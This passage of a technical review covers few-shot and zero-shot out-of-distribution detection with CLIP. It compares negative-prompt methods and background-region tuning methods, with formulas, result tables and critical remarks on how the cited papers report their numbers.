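Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, first tried a hand-written negative prompt and found that CLIP handled negation poorly. The prompt "not a photo of a cat" matched a photograph of a cat better than a photograph of a tiger. The word "not" did have some effect when neither of two captions fitted the picture. In one example, adding it to the less likely caption raised that caption's probability from 0.29 to 0.66.

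Their method, Learn to Say No (LSN), learns three negative prompts for each class. Let $n_c(x)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and a negative prompt for class $c$. For a training image of class $y$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-n_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{-n_c(x)/\tau}}$$

This is the ordinary classification loss with the signs of the similarities reversed. (The published formula uses $1-n_c$, but the 1 cancels.) A dog photograph should match the negative prompt for "dog" less well than those for "cat" and "teapot". A second term, weighted by 0.1, adds the absolute cosine similarity between each pair of a class's three negative prompts. This term is smallest when the prompts are at right angles, so it keeps them from becoming copies of each other.

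The next table shows why LSN doesn't share one negative prompt across classes. The known classes are 100 from ImageNet, the outliers come from the usual four sets, and each row uses only one kind of prompt.

| Prompt | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, shared, with class names | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| Positive, class-specific, without class names | 23.22% | 96.12% |
| Negative, shared, with class names | 81.27% | 82.27% |
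| Negative, class-specific, with class names | 21.94% | 95.47% |
| Negative, class-specific, without class names | 22.48% | 95.43% |

Nie and colleagues explain that a class name conveys most of what is typical of the class, but the learned vectors have to supply the many features that show an image is something else. Leaving out the class name hardly affects the class-specific negative prompts, which then perform about as well as positive prompts without names. This suggests that an LSN negative prompt depends little on what CLIP has learned about a class name such as "dog" and is mostly a classifier learned from the training images.

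To score an image, LSN takes MCM's score and subtracts the smallest softmax value over the negatives, computed at a temperature of 5. With the same approximation as for MCM,

$$S(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left[\big(s_{\max} - \bar s\big) + \frac{\bar n - n_{\min}}{5}\right]$$

where $\bar n$ and $n_{\min}$ are the average and lowest similarities to the negatives. An image scores high if one negative fits it much worse than the others do. An outlier doesn't need to match any negative prompt well, because it's enough that no negative stands out as clearly wrong. LSN can therefore detect outliers without its negatives describing them.

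With the 100 known classes, FPR95 was 14.86% with only positive prompts, 14.58% with only negative ones, and 8.56% with both. Without the diversity term, FPR95 was 10.73%. Three positive prompts and no negative ones gave 15.21%, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more prompts. These results use CoCoOp, a variant of CoOp that adjusts the prompt to each image.

On the standard ImageNet test, adding negative prompts lowered FPR95 from 38.63% to 30.22% and raised AUROC from 91.61% to 92.96%. This required 64 labelled images per class, well beyond the usual few-shot range, because negative prompts perform poorly when trained on few examples. NegLabel achieves an FPR95 of 25.40% without any labelled images. LSN also doubles CoOp's training and inference time.

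### NegPrompt: negatives for any class name

Shared negatives can work with a different score. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, present NegPrompt, which learns two negative templates and combines each with every class name. With 1,000 known classes this gives 2,000 negatives. NegPrompt first trains a positive prompt with CoOp and freezes it. The negatives start as copies of the positive prompt, and three losses then adjust them:

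- The separation loss takes a softmax over the negatives alone and trains each known-class image to spread its probability evenly over them.
- The negative-positive loss, with a weight of 0.1, pulls each negative towards the positive prompt for the same class. This is meant to stop it from drifting to a place where it matches neither known images nor outliers.
- The negative-negative loss, with a weight of 0.05, pushes the two negatives for the same class apart.

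Only the separation loss uses images. It spreads known images evenly over the negatives, whereas outlier exposure spreads outliers evenly over the known classes. Li and colleagues write that this moves the negatives away from the known images, but the formula doesn't require that. A softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, so the loss is the same whether an image has a similarity of 0.3 or 0.1 to every negative.

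The loss reduces the advantage a negative prompt gets from naming the image's class. Before training, the negative prompt for "dog" matches dog photographs better than the negative prompt for "teapot" does. The positive prompts are frozen, so they keep this advantage. In the extreme case, all the negative prompts would match any given image equally well, whatever class they name.

Even such generic negatives could help. NegPrompt's score is MCM's with the negatives added to the denominator, so generic negatives would set a level that a real match has to exceed, much like the boundary in CLIPN, without containing any information about the outlier. Replacing all the negatives with one constant would show how much of NegPrompt's performance comes from this effect, but the paper doesn't include that test or one without the separation loss. Removing the pull towards the positives raises FPR95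 from 23.01% to 27.06%, and removing the negative-negative loss raises it to 26.53%.

NegPrompt had an FPR95 of 23.01% and an AUROC of 94.81% on the standard ImageNet test, using 16 images per class and the ViT-B/16 encoder. CoOp's positive prompts alone had an FPR95 of 38.94%, averaged over the four outlier sets, so the gain is 16 points. The paper reports a gain of 28 points because it gives CoOp's average as 51.68%, which doesn't match its own results on the four sets. CoOp is the safest comparison because NegPrompt uses weights trained on LAION-2B, and several of the other figures come from earlier papers.

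To test whether its negative prompts transfer to new classes, NegPrompt trains on images from only the first 100 ImageNet classes, then inserts the names of the other 900 into the learned templates. Its FPR95 rises only to 25.86%, while CoOp's rises to 45.28% under the same restriction. The first 100 classes in ImageNet's usual order are all animals, so the templates also work for vehicles and furniture. However, a template that mostly ignores the class name would transfer just as easily.

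Positive and negative prompts have to be trained separately. With a tenth of the classes, training them together raised FPR95 to 90.07%. Using one negative template instead of two raised it only to 27.46%.

There is some direct evidence that the negatives match outliers. On all four standard outlier sets, outliers are on average closer to their best negative prompt than to their best positive one, and known images show the opposite pattern. Negatives that merely set a level could produce this too. Harder tests within ImageNet give mixed evidence:

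| Known classes and outliers | MCM, FPR95 | MaxLogit, FPR95 | NegPrompt, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hunting dogs, 55 other four-legged animals | 56.40% | 8.69% | 7.60% |
| 151 common classes, 164 other common classes | 33.05% | 34.34% | 22.89% |

MaxLogit uses the highest class score without a softmax. For hunting dogs, it gets almost all of NegPrompt's improvement over MCM without any negatives, so detection there depends mainly on how well the image matches a known class in absolute terms. With the varied classes, NegPrompt is 11 points better than MaxLogit, so its prompts contribute something beyond a threshold on the best match. The learned positive prompt could account for part of that contribution, but CoOp alone had an FPR95 of 33.89%.

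### LAPT: prompts that start from negative labels

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LAPT*, link prompt tuning to NegLabel. They start the negative prompts from words for other things instead of from "no" and a known class name, and they also collect images for those words. The steps are:

1. Select negative labels as in NegLabel.
2. Put one set of learnable vectors in front of the known names and another in front of the negative labels.
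3. Retrieve web images for every name on both lists. If a retrieved image's similarity to its name is 0.3 or less, use an image from a text-to-image model instead.
4. Train the two sets of vectors to classify the images among all the names, then use NegLabel's score.

LAPT also trains on two kinds of mixture. It mixes an image's vector with the text vector of its name to reduce the effect of a badly chosen image. It also mixes the vectors of known and negative images, as Ding and Pang do with names, to fill the gap between the known classes and the distant negative labels. For example, a mixture of 70% goldfish and 30% orange milkwort counts as 0.7 goldfish and 0.3 orange milkwort in the loss.

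LAPT requires the user to supply only the known class names, but Miyai and colleagues count it as few-shot in their survey because it retrieves or generates images of those classes. It also trains on images of other things, so it is closer to automated outlier exposure than to learning "not this class" from known images alone.

On the standard test, LAPT has an FPR95 of 23.40%, only two points better than NegLabel. The gain is much larger on near outliers, where LAPT improves on the best hand-written template by 10.76 points in FPR95 and 5.71 points in AUROC. Zhang and colleagues found that "The nice ..." generally works better for distant outliers and "a photo of a ..." for near ones. The better template therefore depends on outliers that are not known in advance, and tuning the prompt avoids having to choose one.

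### New classes and new styles

NegPrompt's own transfer test keeps the same kind of photographs and the same outlier sets. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They tuned each method on ImageNet, then replaced the known classes with classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four fine-grained datasets. In a separate test, they kept the ImageNet classes but used new images, including sketches and other artwork. The table shows average FPR95.

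| Method | ImageNet | New classes | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, untuned | 43.93% | 45.84% | 70.84% |
| NegLabel, untuned | 25.40% | 35.82% | 30.26% |
| NegPrompt | 37.34% | 53.66% | 65.30% |
| LAPT | 23.40% | 40.43% | 44.90% |
| KR-NFT | 22.79% | 34.99% | 28.13% |

(For NegPrompt on new classes, Zhu and colleagues print 54.66%, but the three results behind it average 53.66%.)

NegPrompt does worse than untuned MCM on the new classes. The gap comes from the CIFAR datasets, and on CIFAR-10 NegPrompt's FPR95 is 29.21%, against 14.28% for MCM. On the fine-grained datasets, where half the classes are known and the other half are closely related outliers, the learned negatives made almost no difference, with NegPrompt at 68.32% and MCM at 68.72%.

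The comparison may be unfair to NegPrompt. Zhu and colleagues write that they took the ImageNet results of earlier methods from the original papers, yet they report 37.34% for NegPrompt, far from the 23.01% in its own paper, and don't explain the difference. Different pretrained weights could account for some of it. LAPT shows the same pattern without such a discrepancy, beating NegLabel slightly on ImageNet but losing to it by 5 points on new classes and 15 on new styles.

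KR-NFT, Zhu and colleagues' own method, is a successor designed to prevent this loss. It keeps NegLabel's 10,000 negative labels and adjusts their finished text vectors instead of learning new prompts. A text vector $c$ becomes

$$c' = \frac{\alpha \odot c + \beta}{\lVert \alpha \odot c + \beta\rVert}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The known names share one pair of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the negative labels share another. A small network also adjusts both pairs to each image.

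KR-NFT trains on four images per class. It takes 256 random crops of each image, uses the 32 that best match the class name as known examples, and treats the 32 worst matches as outliers. One loss trains the model to classify the known crops, and another lowers the total softmax probability of the known names on the outlier crops. A third loss, with a weight of 100, keeps the new vectors close to the originals by averaging $1 - c\cdot c'$ over pairs of original and new vectors.

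The third loss protects performance on new classes. In an ablation that used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for both lists, adding it cut FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 20.43% to 11.86%, compared with 12.15% for NegLabel. But dropping it from the full method improves the ImageNet result from 22.79% to 19.08%, so the best ImageNet result and the best transfer come from different versions. Zhu and colleagues emphasise a 5.44-point gain over LAPT on new classes, but the gain over untuned NegLabel is only 0.8 points. CLIP and the word list already provided most of the ability to handle new classes, and the tuning mainly had to avoid damaging it.

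### Near outliers

If negative prompts had learned what lies just outside each known class, the benefit should be clearest for near outliers. *Auxiliary Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested LSN with 16 images per class.

| Known classes | Outliers | MCM, FPR95 | LSN, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 similar ImageNet classes | 5.00% | 14.93% |
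| 20 ImageNet classes | 10 similar ImageNet classes | 12.91% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet-1k | Large set of similar classes | 93.90% | 94.42% |

LSN did worse than untuned MCM in all three cases, and its AUROC on the large set was 54.29%, close to chance. It was at a disadvantage because it normally uses more than sixteen images. The large set was also hard for every other method. The best one, which tunes prompts with auxiliary outlier images, had an FPR95 of 87.64%. Miao and colleagues argue that a few images of the known classes offer too little variety to stand in for outliers.

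Nie and colleagues motivate LSN with an example that also shows the problem. A classifier for cats and horses can recognise a cat by its pointed ears, and may then accept a tiger as a cat. A negative prompt for "cat" is supposed to detect features that don't fit a cat. But if horses are the only other animals in the training images, the prompt can learn to respond to hooves, which a tiger doesn't have. Adding more known classes gives the prompt more to learn from, but those classes may not include anything that resembles a tiger.

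Later work has made little progress on near outliers without real images from outside the known classes. The version of KR-NFT without the third loss has an FPR95 of 67.24% on near outliers, compared with 68.18% for NegLabel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to supply the positive and negative prompts. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC was 89.72%, compared with 88.66% for CLIPN. That difference is about as large as the variation between runs. LAPT had a much larger gain of 10.76 points, and its training includes images from outside the known classes and mixtures that fall between those images and the known classes.

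## Can the background of a photograph serve as the outlier?

A labelled photograph of a dog usually shows other things too, such as grass or a sofa. A detector could treat those parts as outliers, so nobody would have to collect extra pictures. LoCoOp, by Miyai and colleagues, does this while tuning prompts with CoOp, and is also meant to correct a flaw in CoOp.

### What CoOp learns besides the class

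Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, developed CoOp because small changes in a prompt can have large effects. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five points. CoOp's prompt for class $i$ consists of $M$ learnable vectors and the embedding $c_i$ of the class name:

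$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i]$$

Each vector has 512 numbers, so the usual 16 vectors have 8,192 trainable numbers in total. Training minimises the ordinary classification loss, $L_{\text{CoOp}} = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of the true class $y$. The gradient passes through the frozen text encoder to the vectors. With 16 images per class, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 66.73% to 71.92%.

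The loss compares each class text with the vector of the whole image, surroundings included. In CLIP's ResNet version, the image vector is a weighted average of the region vectors $f_i$, with attention weights $a_i$. Apart from normalisation, the match with a class text $g$ is therefore

$$g \cdot \sum_i a_i f_i = \sum_i a_i\,(g \cdot f_i)$$

CoOp can increase this sum by moving the text for "dog" towards dogs or the grass around them. In the second case, an outlier photographed on grass would also score higher. With one image per class and MCM as the score, CoOp's FPR95 was 44.81%, worse than untuned CLIP's 42.82%.

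What the vectors have learned is hard to check directly. Zhou and colleagues looked up the dictionary words nearest to them and found "fluffy" and "paw" for a pet dataset, but the full sequences made no sense. On sketches of the ImageNet classes, which usually have little background, CoOp's accuracy gain shrank from 5.2 points to 0.6. This may be because CoOp partly learns the surroundings, but the change of style could also explain it. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) also found that CoOp's vectors overfit the training classes and transfer poorly to others.

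### How LoCoOp finds the background

LoCoOp uses CLIP's local features. The ViT-B/16 encoder divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 regions, and LoCoOp projects each region's vector into the shared space without first merging them into one. This uses CLIP's existing weights. For every training image, LoCoOp then does the following:

1. It computes a softmax over the 1,000 class prompts for each of the 196 regions, which gives the probabilities $p_i$.
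2. It marks a region as background if the true class ranks below the top 200.
3. It trains the prompts to make the predictions for the marked regions as even as possible.

With $R = 200$ as the cut-off (Miyai and colleagues call it $K$), the set of background regions is

$$J = \{\, i : \operatorname{rank}\big(p_i(y)\big) > R \,\}$$

and the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CoOp}} - \frac{\lambda}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} H(p_j), \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

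where $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. LoCoOp chooses the regions again at every step, because the predictions change as the prompts do.

A cut-off as high as 200 is reasonable because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a patch of fur may match many of them better than the correct one. An unrelated region would have the true class in its top 200 about one time in five by chance, so the rule also misses some background, but that should do little harm.

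The entropy term has the same target as outlier exposure. With $\mathcal{U}$ as the uniform distribution over $K$ classes and KL as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only for identical distributions,

$$-H(p) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathcal{U}) - \log K, \qquad H(\mathcal{U}; p) = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) + \log K$$

The first term is LoCoOp's and the second comes from outlier exposure. Both are smallest when $p$ is uniform, but their gradients differ in size. If the model gives 99% of a region's probability to one class and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy term pushes that class's score down about a ninth as strongly as the cross-entropy term does.

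Outlier exposure changes the classifier's weights, whereas LoCoOp changes only the class texts. The vector for the grass stays fixed, and training adjusts the texts until none matches it much better than the others. The formula requires only this even match, as NegPrompt's separation loss does, and that is enough to give a low MCM score, though Miyai and colleagues describe the result as making the background dissimilar to every class text.

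### Scoring the regions as well

LoCoOp works best with a score that also looks at single regions. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add the best local match to the usual global one:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + w \max_{i,m} \frac{e^{\cos(f_i, g_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(f_i, g_k)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 1$$

Here $g_m$ is the text vector of class $m$. The LoCoOp experiments use $w = 1$, and a later version of *GL-MCM* uses 0.5 for ImageNet.

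The local term helps with known objects that share the picture with other things. In one example, MCM rejects a photograph in which a cradle takes up only part of the frame, but the local match is strong enough to accept it. In another, a jacamar, a kind of bird, fills the picture. MCM accepts this photograph, but the local match is too weak because no single region shows enough of the bird. The combined score accepts both photographs.

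Without tuning, MCM has an FPR95 of 42.74%, the local term alone 73.59%, and the combination 35.25%. The local term does poorly alone, probably because it takes the maximum over 196 regions and 1,000 classes, so one accidental match is enough to make it accept an outlier. On Textures, the local term alone accepts 92.39% of the images.

Whether a picture with both known and unknown objects should count as known depends on the application. Miyai and colleagues built a test from COCO in which every known image also contains an object from outside the known classes. GL-MCM lowered FPR95 on this test from 73.96% to 62.21%. A user who wants to reject any image containing anything unfamiliar would want a smaller weight on the local term, or none.

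### Results and cost

The table shows the average FPR95 that Miyai and colleagues report for LoCoOp on the standard ImageNet test. In the same comparison, untuned CLIP has an average FPR95 of 42.82% with MCM and 35.47% with GL-MCM.

| Images per class | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | CoOp, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.81% | 40.17% | 36.58% | 33.52% |
| 2 | 41.85% | 38.89% | 36.91% | 32.30% |
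| 4 | 40.39% | 36.95% | 33.82% | 29.61% |
| 8 | 38.52% | 36.00% | 31.80% | 28.20% |
| 16 | 36.83% | 33.98% | 30.67% | 28.66% |

With 16 images per class, LoCoOp with GL-MCM is 14.2 points better than untuned MCM. Switching the score from MCM to GL-MCM accounts for 7.4 of those points, ordinary prompt tuning for 4.8, and the background loss for 2.0. The background loss matters somewhat more with one image per class, where CoOp does worse than the untuned model and LoCoOp does better.

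Training takes 1.4 times as long as training CoOp and uses 1.1 times as much memory. Training CoOp for 70 passes instead of 50 made no difference, so the extra time doesn't explain the gain.

The cut-off matters only at the extremes. At zero, every region counts as background, including the object, and detection gets worse. Performance improves sharply by 100 and stays high from 200 on. Even at 980, when only about one region per image still qualifies, LoCoOp is clearly better than CoOp. A few clean regions may be enough, or the loss may make prompts less overconfident largely regardless of what the regions show.

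Marking regions where the true class has a probability below 1/1,000 worked equally well, with an FPR95 of 28.65%. Marking regions whose predictions have low entropy gave 36.38%, worse than no background loss at all. Low entropy means CLIP recognises something in the region, so this rule will often pick the object itself.

LoCoOp slightly reduces classification accuracy with 16 images per class, from 72.1% to 71.7%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that this is because the background can be a useful clue. For example, grass makes a dog more likely, but LoCoOp trains the prompts to ignore it. With one image per class, LoCoOp raises accuracy from 66.23% to 66.88%.

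### What backgrounds teach

If backgrounds are mostly scenery, they should help most in detecting outliers that are scenes. The FPR95 results with GL-MCM on individual outlier sets partly support this.

| Outlier set | CoOp, 1 image | LoCoOp, 1 image | CoOp, 16 images | LoCoOp, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 21.30% | 24.61% | 14.60% | 16.05% |
| SUN | 31.66% | 25.62% | 28.48% | 23.44% |
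| Places | 40.44% | 34.00% | 36.49% | 32.87% |
| Textures | 52.93% | 49.86% | 43.13% | 42.28% |

LoCoOp's gains are largest on the two scene collections, and it does slightly worse than CoOp on the plants. With plain MCM and 16 images, however, LoCoOp improves on CoOp there too, from 28.00% to 23.06%. Plants aren't a clean test of new objects, since leaves and grass are common backgrounds.

### Background that is really the object

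LoCoOp chooses background regions using the same predictions it is trying to improve. If CLIP fails to recognise a scarf, the class "scarf" ranks low everywhere in the image, and LoCoOp marks the scarf as background. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows many images in which large parts of the area marked as background lie on the object. This happens more often when CLIP gives the true class a low probability.

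They also sorted 64 images per class by that probability and trained LoCoOp on either the most certain or the least certain ones. FPR95 was clearly worse with the uncertain images. This doesn't prove that the mistaken regions caused the increase, because uncertain images are often poor examples of their class and might harm CoOp as well.

Their remedy, Self-Calibrated Tuning (SCT), keeps LoCoOp's regions but weights the two parts of the loss by the probability $p$ of the true class:

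$$L_{\text{SCT}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda\, p\,\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J} H(p_j)$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, an image with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.1 for classification and 0.18 for the background. For an image with $p = 0.2$, the weights are 0.8 and 0.04. Training therefore uses images that CLIP already recognises mainly for their background, and the others mainly for learning the class.

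In a comparison with 16 images per class, SCT had an FPR95 of 26.47% and LoCoOp had 29.47%. AUROC differed much less, at 93.37% for SCT and 93.10% for LoCoOp. SCT did better than LoCoOp on all four outlier sets, including the plants. Using only one of SCT's two weights improved FPR95 by at most half a percentage point. With one image per class, either weight alone worked almost as well as both.

### Cutting outliers from the photograph

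In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) want outliers that resemble the known classes. They take random crops of the training images and apply the rule that KR-NFT later adopted, in which the crops that match the class prompt best become known examples and those that match it worst become outliers. A poorly matching crop from a photo of a dog might contain a paw and some grass, so it is related to a dog but doesn't really show one.

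The method then learns one prompt for each class and 100 outlier prompts without class names. It uses the candidate-label score, with the learned outlier prompts in place of outlier names. Let $q$ be the total softmax probability of the known classes. For outlier crops, Bai and colleagues found that the loss $\log q$ works better than the more obvious $-\log(1-q)$.

The two losses push on different crops. With $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the derivatives are

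$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[-\log(1-q)\big] = q, \qquad \frac{d}{dz}\log q = 1-q$$

Under the first loss, the crops that still look like a known class influence training the most. Under the second, they have almost no influence, and the crops the detector already rejects have the most. The second approach may help for the same reason as SCT, though it seems backwards, because a crop that strongly resembles a known class may well show the object.

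With four images per class, Bai and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 26.08%, 12.16 points lower than LoCoOp's. But this comparison leaves out SUN, one of the four test sets, and scores LoCoOp with MCM instead of GL-MCM, which gives LoCoOp better results. When SUN is included and LoCoOp is scored with GL-MCM, the two methods are about equal.

| Outlier set | LoCoOp, GL-MCM, 4 images | ID-like prompts, 4 images |
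|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 18.49% | 8.98% |
| SUN | 22.85% | 42.03% |
| Places | 32.38% | 44.00% |
| Textures | 44.72% | 25.27% |
| Average | 29.61% | 30.07% |

Because of the poor result on SUN, Bai and colleagues examined 400 random images from it and judged that 145 belonged to a known class. This overlap can't fully explain the result, since LoCoOp is tested on the same images and accepts far fewer of them. Bai and colleagues also suggest, more convincingly, that crops often contain textures, plants and animals, and so prepare the detector for iNaturalist and Textures but not for whole scenes.

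Crops also did better than real outlier images in a smaller experiment, apparently with 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the average FPR95 on the three outlier sets that did not supply the training outliers.

| Source of real outliers | Trained with real outliers | Trained with crops, 4 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 54.30% | 21.30% |
| SUN | 47.80% | 11.99% |
| Places | 42.96% | 14.90% |
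| Textures | 26.25% | 17.32% |

The average over all four sets was 57.15% with random noise images as outliers and 61.83% with photographs of birds. So the content of the outliers matters here, which counts against the idea that such losses only restrain overconfident prompts.

Li and colleagues list ID-like prompts in their survey among the methods that use outlier images, although every crop comes from a photograph of a known class.

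### Refining the regions

New work often builds on LoCoOp. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) uses it as a baseline for an autonomous AI research system, and two recent successors try to choose or weight the regions better.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add a prompt for the background itself, made of learnable vectors without a class name. Their method, Mambo, compares this prompt with each region and lowers the result for regions that resemble the true class. It marks a region as background if the adjusted similarity exceeds

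$$\theta = \bar s - \alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation over the image's regions, and $p$ is again the probability of the true class. A confident prediction lowers the threshold, so more regions count as background. An uncertain one raises it. The formulas leave open how the background prompt learns, because it enters the published training loss only through this yes-or-no choice, which passes no gradient.

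FoBoR, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background*, is an addition to these methods. It gives background regions different weights, on the grounds that grass behind a dog is more misleading than an aeroplane would be. The weight of region $i$ is

$$w_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(5\,p\,r_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the region's share of the attention. If 100 background regions share the attention equally and $p$ is 0.9, every weight is 0.51. The weights therefore differ noticeably only when a few regions attract most of the attention. Attention also measures how much a region contributes to the image vector, which isn't the same as how often grass appears with dogs.

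FoBoR also identifies parts of the object that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears, and trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on them. With 16 images per class, the background weights lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.07%. Adding the training on the lookalike parts left it almost unchanged, at 28.16%.

Each paper also reran the earlier methods. The results show how uncertain the ranking is, especially with one image per class.

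| Results in the paper on | Images per class | LoCoOp | SCT | Mambo | Mambo with FoBoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 1 | 33.52% | | | |
| SCT | 1 | 34.94% | 31.09% | | |
| Mambo | 1 | 32.27% | 33.56% | 30.38% | |
| FoBoR | 1 | 35.45% | 38.65% | 35.11% | 31.48% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 28.66% | | | |
| SCT | 16 | 29.47% | 26.47% | | |
| Mambo | 16 | 29.01% | 27.78% | 25.31% | |
| FoBoR | 16 | 30.60% | 29.25% | 27.12% | 26.02% |

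SCT and Mambo both do best in their own papers. With one image, SCT beats LoCoOp in the SCT paper but loses to it in the two later ones. With 16 images, the order is consistent, though the gaps are smaller than originally claimed. Mambo uses a different score from LoCoOp and SCT, so its lead doesn't come only from better regions. Local-Prompt has a lower FPR95 (24.88%) than Mambo in Cai and colleagues' own 16-image results, although they describe Mambo as the best method in every setting.

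Both methods show the same trade-off, with better results on scenes (SUN) and worse results on plants (iNaturalist). With one image per class, adding FoBoR to LoCoOp lowered FPR95 on SUN from 29.61% to 25.29% but raised it on iNaturalist from 22.74% to 27.85%. Mambo's two refinements of its background prompt improved results on SUN by 5.2 points and worsened them on iNaturalist by 2.7 points.

The limits of the approach are clearer with near outliers. Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 57.50% for LoCoOp and 54.78% for Mambo with FoBoR on a mixture of SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O (images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misjudge). Tuning may even do harm in tests with only 10 or 20 known classes. With 10 ImageNet classes as known and 20 similar ones as outliers, Yu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.20% for LoCoOp and 25.10% for SCT, while Miao and colleagues report 5.00% for untuned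 MCM on the same pairing.

Yu and colleagues say they used a cut-off of 200 in all experiments, but no region can rank below 200th in the small tests with 10 classes. For those tests, they must have used another cut-off, prompts tuned on more classes, or no background at all. Even with a suitable cut-off, a photograph of a husky may provide snow, a sledge and a fence as outliers, but it is unlikely to contain a wolf.

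## Do zero-shot detectors match fine-tuned ones?

On the standard ImageNet test, the best zero-shot detectors make fewer errors than the usual baselines fine-tuned on the whole training set. The table compares the families, all with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Accuracy is the share of known-class images that the model labels correctly, and the table lists it only where Miyai and colleagues report it. "Stream" means the detector also adapts to the test images.

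| Method | Year | Images of known classes | Trained part | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 2022 | none | none | 42.82% | 90.76% | 67.0% |
| CLIPN | 2023 | none | second text encoder | 31.10% | 93.10% | |
| NegLabel | 2024 | none | none | 25.40% | 94.21% | |
| Chen and colleagues | 2024 | none | none | 17.51% | 95.76% | |
| Peng and colleagues | 2026 | none | none | 22.37% | 94.52% | |
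| TANL | 2026 | none, but stream | none | 9.81% | 97.97% | |
| LoCoOp | 2023 | 16 per class | prompt | 28.66% | 93.52% | 71.7% |
| Local-Prompt | 2025 | 16 per class | prompts | 24.88% | 94.40% | |
| KR-NFT | 2025 | 4 per class | adjustment of text vectors | 22.79% | | |
| TINS | 2026 | 16 per class and stream | negative text vectors | 6.72% | 98.51% | |
| KNN | 2023 | training set | CLIP | 42.19% | 90.97% | 79.6% |
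| NPOS | 2023 | training set | image encoder | 37.93% | 91.22% | 79.4% |
| DynProto | 2026 | training set and stream | none | 9.52% | 97.78% | |

NPOS fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder with synthetic outliers, and KNN scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images. Miyai and colleagues took the results for both methods from the NPOS paper. Jiang and colleagues report the same figures, so the two papers aren't independent evidence for them. When Miyai and colleagues ran NPOS themselves, its FPR95 was 42.20%, compared with 37.93% in the NPOS paper.

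Even the lower figure is much worse than NegLabel's 25.40%. But these baselines date from 2023, and researchers have kept improving negative labels since then, mostly on the same four outlier sets. The gap therefore partly reflects a comparison of newer methods with older ones.

### The same score with more training

NPOS and NegLabel differ in both their scores and their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Miyai and colleagues ran a better test, using the same two scores on three versions of one CLIP model. The first two rows of the table show FPR95.

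| | Untuned CLIP | CoOp, 16 images per class | NPOS, whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM score | 42.82% | 36.83% | 42.20% |
| GL-MCM score | 35.47% | 30.67% | 36.86% |
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 72.1% | 79.4% |

Tuning a prompt on 16 images per class raises accuracy by about 5 points and lowers FPR95 by 5 to 6 points. Full fine-tuning adds another 7 points of accuracy, but FPR95 returns to roughly its value before any tuning.

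That average combines improvements on some datasets with worse results on others. With the MCM score, NPOS lowered FPR95 from 30.94% to 19.59% on iNaturalist and from 57.91% to 51.12% on Textures, but raised it on the scene collections, from 37.67% to 48.26% on SUN and from 44.76% to 49.82% on Places.

An older score called Energy seems to tell a different story. Jiang and colleagues list an FPR95 of 82.21% for Energy on untuned CLIP and 39.89% on fine-tuned CLIP. Some of this 42-point gain may come from the scale of the numbers, however. Energy is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, expand it for similarities that differ little from one another. At a temperature of 1, the leading terms are

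$$\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)} \approx \log K + \bar s(x)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity to all the known names. With 1,000 names, one good match hardly affects this average. With widely spread class scores, the largest term dominates instead.

Wang and colleagues report 54.80% for Energy on an untuned CLIP, close to their 52.49% for the highest class score alone, which suggests that they used a small temperature. Measured against their Energy result, fine-tuning gains about 15 points instead of 42, although they also used different pretrained weights. So fine-tuning can help detection a lot with one score and not at all with another.

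### Why accuracy and detection come apart

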